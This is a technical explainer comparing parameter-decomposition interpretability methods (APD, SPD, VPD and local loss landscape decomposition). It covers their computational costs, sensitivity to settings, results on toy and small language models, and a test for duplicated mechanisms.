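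The 2026 decomposition used even less memory. Its rank-one pieces take either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers each, depending on the matrix, so all 38,912 of them take between 60 and 149 million numbers. That is two to five times the size of the weights they replace, so memory is no longer a problem for a model of this size. However, a mechanism of higher rank is now split into several pieces that someone has to group together. When Apollo Research announced APD, it already planned to find rank-one pieces first and group them afterwards, whereas APD was meant to do both at once.

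Another suggestion is to decompose one layer at a time. Each layer of the same language model has about 7 million weights and 9,728 pieces. Storing each piece as a component the size of a layer would take 69 billion numbers, a sixteenth of the total for the whole model. But this approach gives up mechanisms that span several layers, which were a main reason for working with whole parameter vectors. Attributions would also still have to be computed for 50,277 outputs. One could compute them for the layer's own 768 outputs instead, but then a component would count as active even if later layers did not use its effect.

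For the attributions, Braun and colleagues suggest a technique from particle physics called stochastic sources, which they did not test. Let $e_o$ be a component's estimated effect on output $o$. Instead of running a backward pass from each output, one gives every output a random sign $r_o$, either 1 or −1, and runs a single pass from the signed sum of the outputs. This gives

$$z=\sum_o r_oe_o,\qquad \mathbb E[z^2]=\sum_o e_o^2=d\,A_c^2,$$

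because the signs are independent and the cross terms average to zero. The estimate $z^2/d$ therefore equals the squared attribution on average.

A single estimate can be far off. If a component raises one output by 1 and lowers another by 1, its attribution is 1, but one random draw gives either 1.41 or 0. When the effect is spread over many outputs, averaging $n$ draws gives a typical relative error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$ in the squared attribution. This is 14% for 100 draws, so 100 backward passes could roughly replace 50,000. These random errors are less harmful than a consistent bias, but a bad draw could still make top-k selection drop a component needed for that input.

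Braun and colleagues also argue that sparse dictionaries might require more resources than APD, because researchers would have to train one for every layer and find the connections between them, without knowing in advance how large the dictionaries should be. But APD as published uses more memory. A transcoder with 32,000 latents on a layer of width 768 stores about 49 million numbers, so four of them store about 200 million, compared with 1.1 trillion for full APD components. The gap is much smaller for rank-one pieces, which also cover the attention layers.

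"Interpretability in Parameter Space" says that APD might be worth the extra computation because it could reach goals that dictionary learning has struggled with. That may be so, but it depends on how well APD works in larger networks, which is hard to test because APD takes so much computation.

### The settings of the five experiments

APD needs many settings besides the number of components. Braun and colleagues used these, where "expected features" is the average number of features (or functions) active on an input:

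| Network | Components | Steps | Batch size | $k$ | Expected features | Faithfulness | Minimality ($\beta$) | Simplicity ($\alpha$) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | not stated | 20,000 | 2,048 | 0.211 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 50 | 20,000 | 2,048 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 130 | 40,000 | 2,048 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
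| 100 functions, two layers | 200 | 10,000 | 2,048 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Four functions, set by hand | 4 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 0.2217 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

No single rule connects $k$ with the expected number of features. In the networks with 100 functions, $k$ is large enough for batches with unusually many active features, and the same seems true of the hand-built network. A batch of 10,000 inputs has 2,000 active functions on average, and APD keeps 2,217 components, about five standard deviations above that average.

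In the toy models of superposition, $k$ is below the expected number of active features. The gap is largest with 40 features, where $k$ is half the expected number. About 60% of the inputs to that model contain at least two active features. Weak features that produce no output may explain some of the gap, but applying the rule for the 100-function networks to the 40-feature model would give a $k$ more than twice as large.

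The loss coefficients vary even more. The experiments used Adam, whose steps hardly change when the whole loss is multiplied by a constant, so only the ratios between the coefficients matter. The ratio of minimality to faithfulness ranges from 1 to 50, and the ratio of simplicity to minimality from 0.7 to 10. Copying these values to another network would be risky. The paper's main text also defines the faithfulness loss as an average over the weights, whereas its appendix defines it as a sum. For the one-layer network, the two definitions differ by a factor of 100,000.

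The table omits some choices, such as the extra loss on hidden activations. In the one-layer network, APD also rescaled one factor of every component at each step, though Braun and colleagues expected this to be unnecessary with other settings.

They caution that many of these differences don't come from careful comparisons, and they expected more uniform settings to give similar results. In their experience, the learning-rate schedule, the number of steps, the batch size and $p$ made little difference. The loss coefficients mattered most, followed by $k$. In their paper on SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues emphasize $k$ more, calling it "hyper-sensitive", and say that APD finds the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. Neither paper measures how wide that range is.

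Sharkey told Filan that it was hard to say which setting was most delicate, because several had to be right at once. When Filan asked what happens if the number of components is slightly wrong, Sharkey couldn't recall exactly, but said that some runs learn most of the features and miss a few, while others are much noisier and fail altogether.

### Searching for the known answer

The team chose $k$ by searching for a value that recovered the mechanisms they already knew the network contained. Sharkey was open about this and wanted a method that would work with any reasonable value.

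The toy experiments show that APD finds the expected components at some settings, but not that a researcher who didn't know the components would have chosen those settings. The experiments are still informative because a search for settings can fail, as it did on the models with an identity layer. But success after such a search is weaker evidence than success at settings fixed in advance.

A real network has no list of mechanisms to check a decomposition against, and the average number in use is one of the things the decomposition should reveal. This number can also vary a lot within a network. In the 2026 language model, an average position in a text needed 205 rank-one pieces, of which 19 were in the second layer and 92 in the last. These numbers would have been hard to guess beforehand.

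Setting $k$ too low raises the output error, but setting it too high may leave the error low while splitting mechanisms across components, so the output error alone is not enough to choose $k$. Braun and colleagues detected such splitting with a test that relied on knowing how many components an input needed.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several ways to check a decomposition when the correct answer is unknown. They wrote these for SPD, but most could also be used for APD. One can require the decomposed model to perform nearly as well as the original, or estimate how much noise superposition should cause and reject settings with larger errors. If a few mechanisms are known, one can check for those. A language model's embedding matrix, for example, should have one mechanism for each token. If none are known, one can insert an identity matrix into the network and check whether the method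 recovers it as a single high-rank component. APD couldn't pass this last test even in a network with five features.

Searching for good settings also multiplies the computation. Trying every combination of five values each for $k$ and the two coefficient ratios takes 125 runs. That is feasible for a toy model, but hardly for a network in which a single run already needs too much compute.

### The hand-built network

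The hardest of the five networks to decompose was the one whose weights Mendel had set by hand. Its input is a number $x$ between 0 and 5 together with four control bits, each of which is on with probability 0.05. Each bit switches on one function of the form

$$F(x)=a\cos(bx+c)+d\sin(ex+f)+g,$$

with its own random coefficients. The output approximates the sum of the functions whose bits are on.

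Each function has ten ReLU neurons, usually scattered over both of the network's layers. Each neuron takes $x$ and its function's control bit as input, and adds to the network's single output. For example, a neuron with a bias of −12 could have a weight of 1 on $x$ and 10 on the control bit. When the bit is off, the neuron's input is $x-12$, which is always negative, so it outputs zero. When the bit is on, its input is $x-2$, so it adds a straight line that starts at $x=2$. Ten neurons whose lines start at different points can approximate a curve.

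No neuron serves two functions, so there is no superposition to undo. APD only has to sort 120 nonzero weights into four groups of 30. Yet this took 200,000 steps with 10,000 inputs each, or two billion inputs in total, and small changes in the settings led to very different results. Sharkey said the network gave the team "a lot of grief". Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the decomposition they show from many runs with different numbers of layers and functions.

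Even that decomposition has errors. Most of the weights in each component belong to a single function, but some output weights are in the wrong components, and some entries are nonzero where the target model has no weight. The sparse forward pass still reproduces all four curves almost perfectly, so checking only the output would not reveal these errors.

It is unclear why this network was so difficult. Braun and colleagues suspect it was because the network was never trained. Sharkey blamed the gradient attributions, but using one-by-one ablation instead had made little difference. The rank penalty's bias towards single layers might explain the misplaced output weights, though probably not the general instability. Training a network on the same four functions would have been a natural test of the first explanation, although training might also have made neurons serve several functions.

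### Why APD is so sensitive

Braun and colleagues hoped that the problem would shrink in larger networks. They had less trouble with their larger toy models, and suspected that features interfere too much when there are only a few dimensions. The toy models of superposition are consistent with this, since the larger one was easier to decompose. The root mean square cosine between two feature directions is 0.61 in the smaller model's pentagon, but can be as low as 0.28 for 40 directions in ten dimensions.

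The other networks fit less well. The hand-built network, which has no overlapping features, was the most sensitive. Sensitivity also increased with depth across the networks with one, two and three layers, even though all three had a residual stream 1,000 numbers wide. Real language models are very wide, which seems to reduce sensitivity, but also very deep, which seems to increase it.

One cause of this sensitivity, according to Bushnaq and colleagues, is top-k selection, which makes the result depend on small differences between components. Suppose components A and B each hold about half of two functions, and A has a slightly larger attribution for both. If APD keeps one component per input, it always selects A and trains it to compute both functions. Only the faithfulness loss trains B, and it shrinks B as A grows, until B has no effect. If B had started with a slightly larger attribution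 for one of the functions, each component could have ended up with one function, which is the correct result.

The rank penalty discourages such a merger only if its coefficient is large enough. If the coefficient is too large, the penalty shrinks the components and so conflicts with faithfulness. This conflict is the other cause that Bushnaq and colleagues stress. The coefficient therefore has a limited range that avoids both merging and shrinkage, which may explain why the loss coefficients mattered so much. Errors in the attributions can make the problem worse by selecting the wrong components.

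The evidence is strongest for the effect of rank. Apollo Research noticed that restricting the components' rank tended to make APD more stable, and the rank-one constraint in the two-layer network also nearly removed the splitting. Both observations come from APD itself rather than from a successor that changed several things at once.

The case against top-k selection is plausible but less direct. An earlier version of APD without top-k selection worked worse, but it also lacked the sparse forward pass, so the comparison is a poor test.

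In SPD's experiments, every loss coefficient was 1 except the one on importance, which ranged from 0.000005 to 0.003 depending on the network. SPD therefore needs much less tuning than APD, but still some. Its results on the deeper networks still varied with the random seed, so part of the difficulty with depth may not be specific to APD.

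## What later decomposition methods kept and replaced

Three of APD's developers, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, soon replaced most of its techniques. They published stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in June 2025 and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in 2026, by which time they worked at the company Goodfire. Like APD, both methods look for parts that add up to the target model's weights, with only a few of those parts mattering on any one input.

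### The sum to the original weights

SPD uses essentially the same faithfulness loss as APD, so its parts add up to the weights only approximately. VPD makes the sum exact by giving every weight matrix a leftover component:

$$\Delta=W-\sum_c U_cV_c^\top .$$

A leftover also allowed meaningless components to pass the weak definition of inactivity. VPD guards against this by always treating $\Delta$ as unimportant, so the output has to stay the same whether $\Delta$ is on, off or partly on. A separate penalty keeps $\Delta$ small. In the 2026 language model, the pieces without their leftovers give a prediction loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the target model.

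### Rank-one pieces and how to group them

Each $U_cV_c^\top$ in the formula is a column times a row and lies in a single weight matrix. These rank-one pieces replace APD's full-size components. A matrix can be split into more pieces than its rank, so the methods can still find mechanisms in superposition. Since no piece can have a lower rank, SPD dropped the rank penalty, which also eliminated the shrinkage.

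But two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix, and SPD has no reason to separate them. VPD therefore penalizes pieces that are needed often. If $s_c$ is the number of positions in a batch at which piece $c$ is needed, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c).$$

One piece needed at 200 positions adds 1,530 to this sum, while two pieces needed at 100 positions each add a total of 1,332. Counting active pieces would give 200 in both cases. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the form of the sum largely by trial and error.

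Later methods also have to put the pieces of a larger mechanism back together. SPD relied on grouping them by hand. VPD uses an algorithm that starts with each piece in its own group and keeps merging pairs, usually those that shorten the description most. It then returns to the point where merging stopped shortening the description. For two rank-one pieces that are active equally often, the condition for merging is the same as in APD's description-length formula.

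The algorithm compares pieces only at the same position in a text, so it can miss an attention mechanism whose query and key parts act at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully and seldom used the groups it produced, because most individual pieces were already interpretable. APD was meant to find whole mechanisms across layers in a single step, and that goal is still largely unmet for language models.

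Another drawback of grouping afterwards is that it makes VPD's test stricter than necessary. If an input doesn't use a rank-two mechanism, that mechanism only needs to be removable as a whole, but VPD tests its two pieces separately.

### A learned importance value for each piece

SPD replaces both gradient attribution and top-k selection with causal importance, a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 assigned to each piece on each input. A piece with importance 0 should be entirely removable, and a piece with importance 1 has to stay at full strength. For each piece, a very small neural network predicts $g_c$ from how strongly the matrix's input aligns with the piece's input direction.

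To train these predictions, SPD multiplies each piece by a random mask:

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. One with importance 0.3 gets a strength between 30% and 100%, and one with importance 0 gets a strength between 0% and 100%. SPD runs the network with the masked pieces and penalizes any difference from the target model's output. It also penalizes the importances, because otherwise it could set them all to 1 and reproduce the output perfectly.

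The strict definition of inactivity covers a range of settings, and each draw of the masks is one of them. SPD can't check every setting, but it samples from the whole range over many training steps.

In the earlier example, a network with one weight of 2 is split into 2, 5 and −5. APD's sparse forward pass can switch off the 5 and the −5 together and get the right output. If SPD gives them an importance of 0, it might draw masks of 0.9 and 0.2, so that on an input of 1 the output is $2+4.5-1=5.5$ instead of 2. The average squared error over all draws is $25/6\approx4.2$. Raising both importances to 1 would remove the error but increase the importance penalty. Shrinking the two pieces to zero removes the error without increasing the penalty, and leaves the correct decomposition.

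SPD doesn't require specifying in advance how many pieces an input uses. Pieces with an importance of 0 are still partly on in nearly every draw, so, unlike APD's unselected components, they receive gradients that can correct a wrong prediction. The strength of the importance penalty still needs tuning. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* describes both SPD's sensitivity to settings and its computational cost as "non-trivial" or close to it.

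In one apparent case of that sensitivity, a strong importance penalty split the 100-function network's output matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that a flaw in the original implementation allowed slightly negative masks, and that most of the splitting disappears without them.

Language models need a more elaborate importance function. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" probably matters more for what follows, but a function that processes only one word at a time may be unable to distinguish it from the first. They therefore added a small attention network that compares positions.

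VPD predicts all the importances with one transformer, which reads the inputs to every decomposed matrix at every position, including later ones. The transformer's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it helps to decompose. VPD avoids APD's 50,000 backward passes per step, but this transformer adds a lot of computation.

### Why random masks were not enough

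With thousands of pieces, random masks produce rather similar networks. If 10,000 pieces have an importance of 0, their masks average between 0.49 and 0.51 in almost every draw. About half of the unimportant weight therefore remains. APD trains with all of it removed, a case that random masks almost never produce.

Random masks are also unlikely to remove pieces in harmful combinations. Suppose 200 supposedly unimportant pieces each change an output by 0.1 on every input, half of them upwards and half downwards. With all of them on, the changes cancel. Random masks typically leave a total change of about 0.4, but removing only the pieces that push downwards leaves a change of 10. The decomposition is flawed, because this same ablation does damage on every input, but random sampling would make the flaw look minor.

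Bushnaq and colleagues report that attempts to decompose language models with random masks alone ran into several such problems. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that looks for the most damaging masks:

1. It runs the network with the current masks and measures the error in the output.
2. It uses gradients to change every $r_c$ in the direction that increases the error, keeping each one between 0 and 1.
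3. After a few rounds, VPD trains the pieces and the importance function to reduce the error under the masks it has found.

The adversary can't weaken a piece with importance 1. VPD can therefore protect the output by raising a piece's importance, which is penalized, or by changing the pieces until the unimportant ones don't affect the output.

A full search at every training step would take too much computation, so VPD carries the values of $r_c$ over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per step. For evaluation, it starts a new search and applies the same masks to a whole batch of texts. Random masks still supply half of the reconstruction loss. They prevent training from stalling early on and from putting too little weight on ordinary ablations compared with the worst ones.

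In a control run that differed only in leaving out the adversary, the model's predictions were much worse when the unimportant pieces were turned nearly all the way down, as one would expect if random masks rarely test this setting. The 2026 decomposition was trained with the adversary, but a long enough search still breaks it. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search method relatively primitive, so a better one might break it sooner.

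### From toy models to language models

Christensen and Riggs Smith first applied SPD to a transformer with two attention layers, each with one head. They had trained it to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and predict the token that followed it. This takes two steps. The position after the special token first has to receive the information that it follows that token, and the final position then has to find that position and copy its token.

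SPD found one piece in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix. The second value matrix had 11, presumably because it has to transmit which of 128 tokens to predict. This matches the expected algorithm, and the decomposed model reproduced the output almost exactly. But its first-layer attention pattern differed noticeably from the original's, with a divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer.

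They also trained on a loss that sets every mask exactly equal to its importance. Bushnaq and colleagues later deliberately left this loss out of VPD, because it makes near-perfect reconstruction trivial whether or not the pieces capture the original computation. The random masks provide some protection against this, but closely matching outputs are still weaker evidence here than they appear to be that the pieces capture that computation.

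The same study also applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters. It used only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD found 96 active pieces. Suppressing two directions in the first layer for Bryant, or one for Woods, made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other examples tested.

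However, two sentences leave most of the weights unconstrained. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) repeated this kind of decomposition on two lines of Python code in a 12-layer model. Removing the resulting pieces badly disrupted the model on unrelated text. They fixed this by also training on ordinary text, with a leftover component in each matrix to hold everything the two lines don't use. They could then erase either completion with almost no effect elsewhere.

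The 2026 VPD paper was the first to decompose all the attention and neuron weights of a language model, which had 67 million parameters. VPD started with 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks and without the leftover components. The last column gives the share of its training that the target model had completed when it reached the same loss.

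| Pieces left on | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the closest equivalent to APD's sparse forward pass. The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training.

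The pieces seem to be meaningful. For example, one query piece and one key piece, both needed at more than 96% of positions, together make the model attend to the last few tokens. They do this across several attention heads, so a study of single heads would have split up the mechanism. Removing the query piece greatly weakens the behaviour.

Training with different random seeds produces pieces that are only partly similar. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the pieces from different runs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for their input and output directions and 0.28 for whole pieces, compared with 0.01 for whole pieces before training. Two kinds of transcoder with their usual training scored 0.81 and 0.61. A network may have many equally good decompositions, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, or training may not be finding the best one.

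For a given number of active parts, VPD harmed the model's predictions less than transcoders trained in the usual way did. Training the transcoders on the final output too removed that advantage, but those transcoders then did badly in any setup other than the one used in training.

Of these papers, only the SPD paper compares its results directly with APD's, and only on toy models. Christensen and Riggs Smith describe APD without running it, and the VPD paper cites it as a predecessor. There is no direct measurement of how much better VPD is than APD, or of which change matters most. APD couldn't have run on the 2026 model. Even the newer methods have only reached models of around 100 million parameters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts this at one to three orders of magnitude below the Gemma 2 models, which have publicly available sparse dictionaries.

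### A method that kept the gradients

Local loss landscape decomposition made nearly the opposite choice. It kept gradients and batch top-k but gave up the sum to the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, start by pairing each input with the network's output on another, randomly chosen input. They then compute how a small change in each weight would move the first output towards or away from the second. This gradient is as long as the parameter vector, and the method tries to rebuild it from a few learned directions:

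$$\nabla_W D\approx V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla_W D .$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two outputs, and $V^{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient of $D$ into one score per direction. $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest scores in the batch, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns those back into a gradient. The training loss is the size of the reconstruction error relative to the original gradient.

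The resulting directions describe ways to change the network rather than parts of it. They have no natural size, and the method is as likely to find a direction as its opposite. One can move the weights along a direction to see which outputs change, but removing a direction, unlike removing an APD component, has no definite meaning.

On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the directions were nearly parallel to the target's, and the gradient error was 19%. The error was 6.4% for a network that mixes ten inputs through five hidden dimensions, and 32% for one that squares five numbers. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 32% error partly to their choice of $k$, which allowed only half a direction per input on average.

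They also decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories into 100 directions. Many corresponded to recognizable patterns, such as predicting "you" after "Thank", but the error was 40%. They describe these results as mainly qualitative, and they too report no comparison with APD.

Like APD's attributions, these gradients measure only the effect of small changes. In the network that squares numbers, moving the weights far along one direction began to affect other outputs, though much less than the intended one. Chrisman and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that gradients work as well as they do, and suspect this is because large networks have more parameters than they need. SPD instead requires that unimportant pieces can be removed entirely.

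### Whether few components means missed duplicates

All the methods whose parts must sum to the network's weights, including APD, try to reproduce the output with as few parts as possible. This may be a mistake if a network has learned the same thing twice. Suppose a model chooses between 16 tokens, and two separate mechanisms each add 10 to the right token's logit, while the other logits are 0. With both mechanisms, the right token has a probability above 99.9999%. With one it still has 99.93%, and with neither it has 6%. Leaving out the second mechanism barely changes the output, so a method that minimizes the number of parts will leave it out.

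Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a test for this in July 2026. They remove a piece from the full model and, separately, from a circuit that contains only the pieces marked as active. If the piece has a duplicate among the inactive pieces, removing it should do little harm in the full model, where the duplicate takes over, and more in the circuit. They flagged pieces whose removal raised the divergence from the original output by less than 0.1 in the full model but more than 0.2 in the circuit.

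The test was checked on a small model built with known duplicates. The model copies a number using two attention layers, and randomly switching off one layer or the other during training forced each to learn to copy by itself. The test flagged many attention pieces in this model, which means the decomposition had missed their duplicates.

They then applied the test to two decompositions of language models. The one based on two lines of Python appeared complete. The other, which covered everything the 67-million-parameter model does with CSS, a language for styling web pages, showed preliminary signs of missing duplicates. The test is informative for only a small fraction of pieces, because most either matter too much in the full model or too little in the circuit.

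The same concern applies to Braun and colleagues' minimality loss. A second copy of a mechanism hardly improves the match with the target's output but counts toward the limit that $k$ sets on active components. Putting both copies in one component would avoid this but would usually increase the rank penalty. The faithfulness loss ensures that the second copy is included in the sum of the components, but that copy can end up in a component that APD rarely or never selects.

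The strict definition of inactivity doesn't prevent this. As long as the first copy is on, the second counts as inactive because it can have any strength without noticeably changing the output. A better adversary wouldn't help either. APD's gradients may add to the problem, because both copies can get attributions close to zero when both are on and the softmax is saturated.

Deleting the component for a fact might not erase the fact from a model, because the model could still produce it from a second copy. Vigouroux and Sharkey didn't run their test on APD, and the networks in the 2025 paper weren't designed to contain duplicates, so it is unknown how often APD would miss them.
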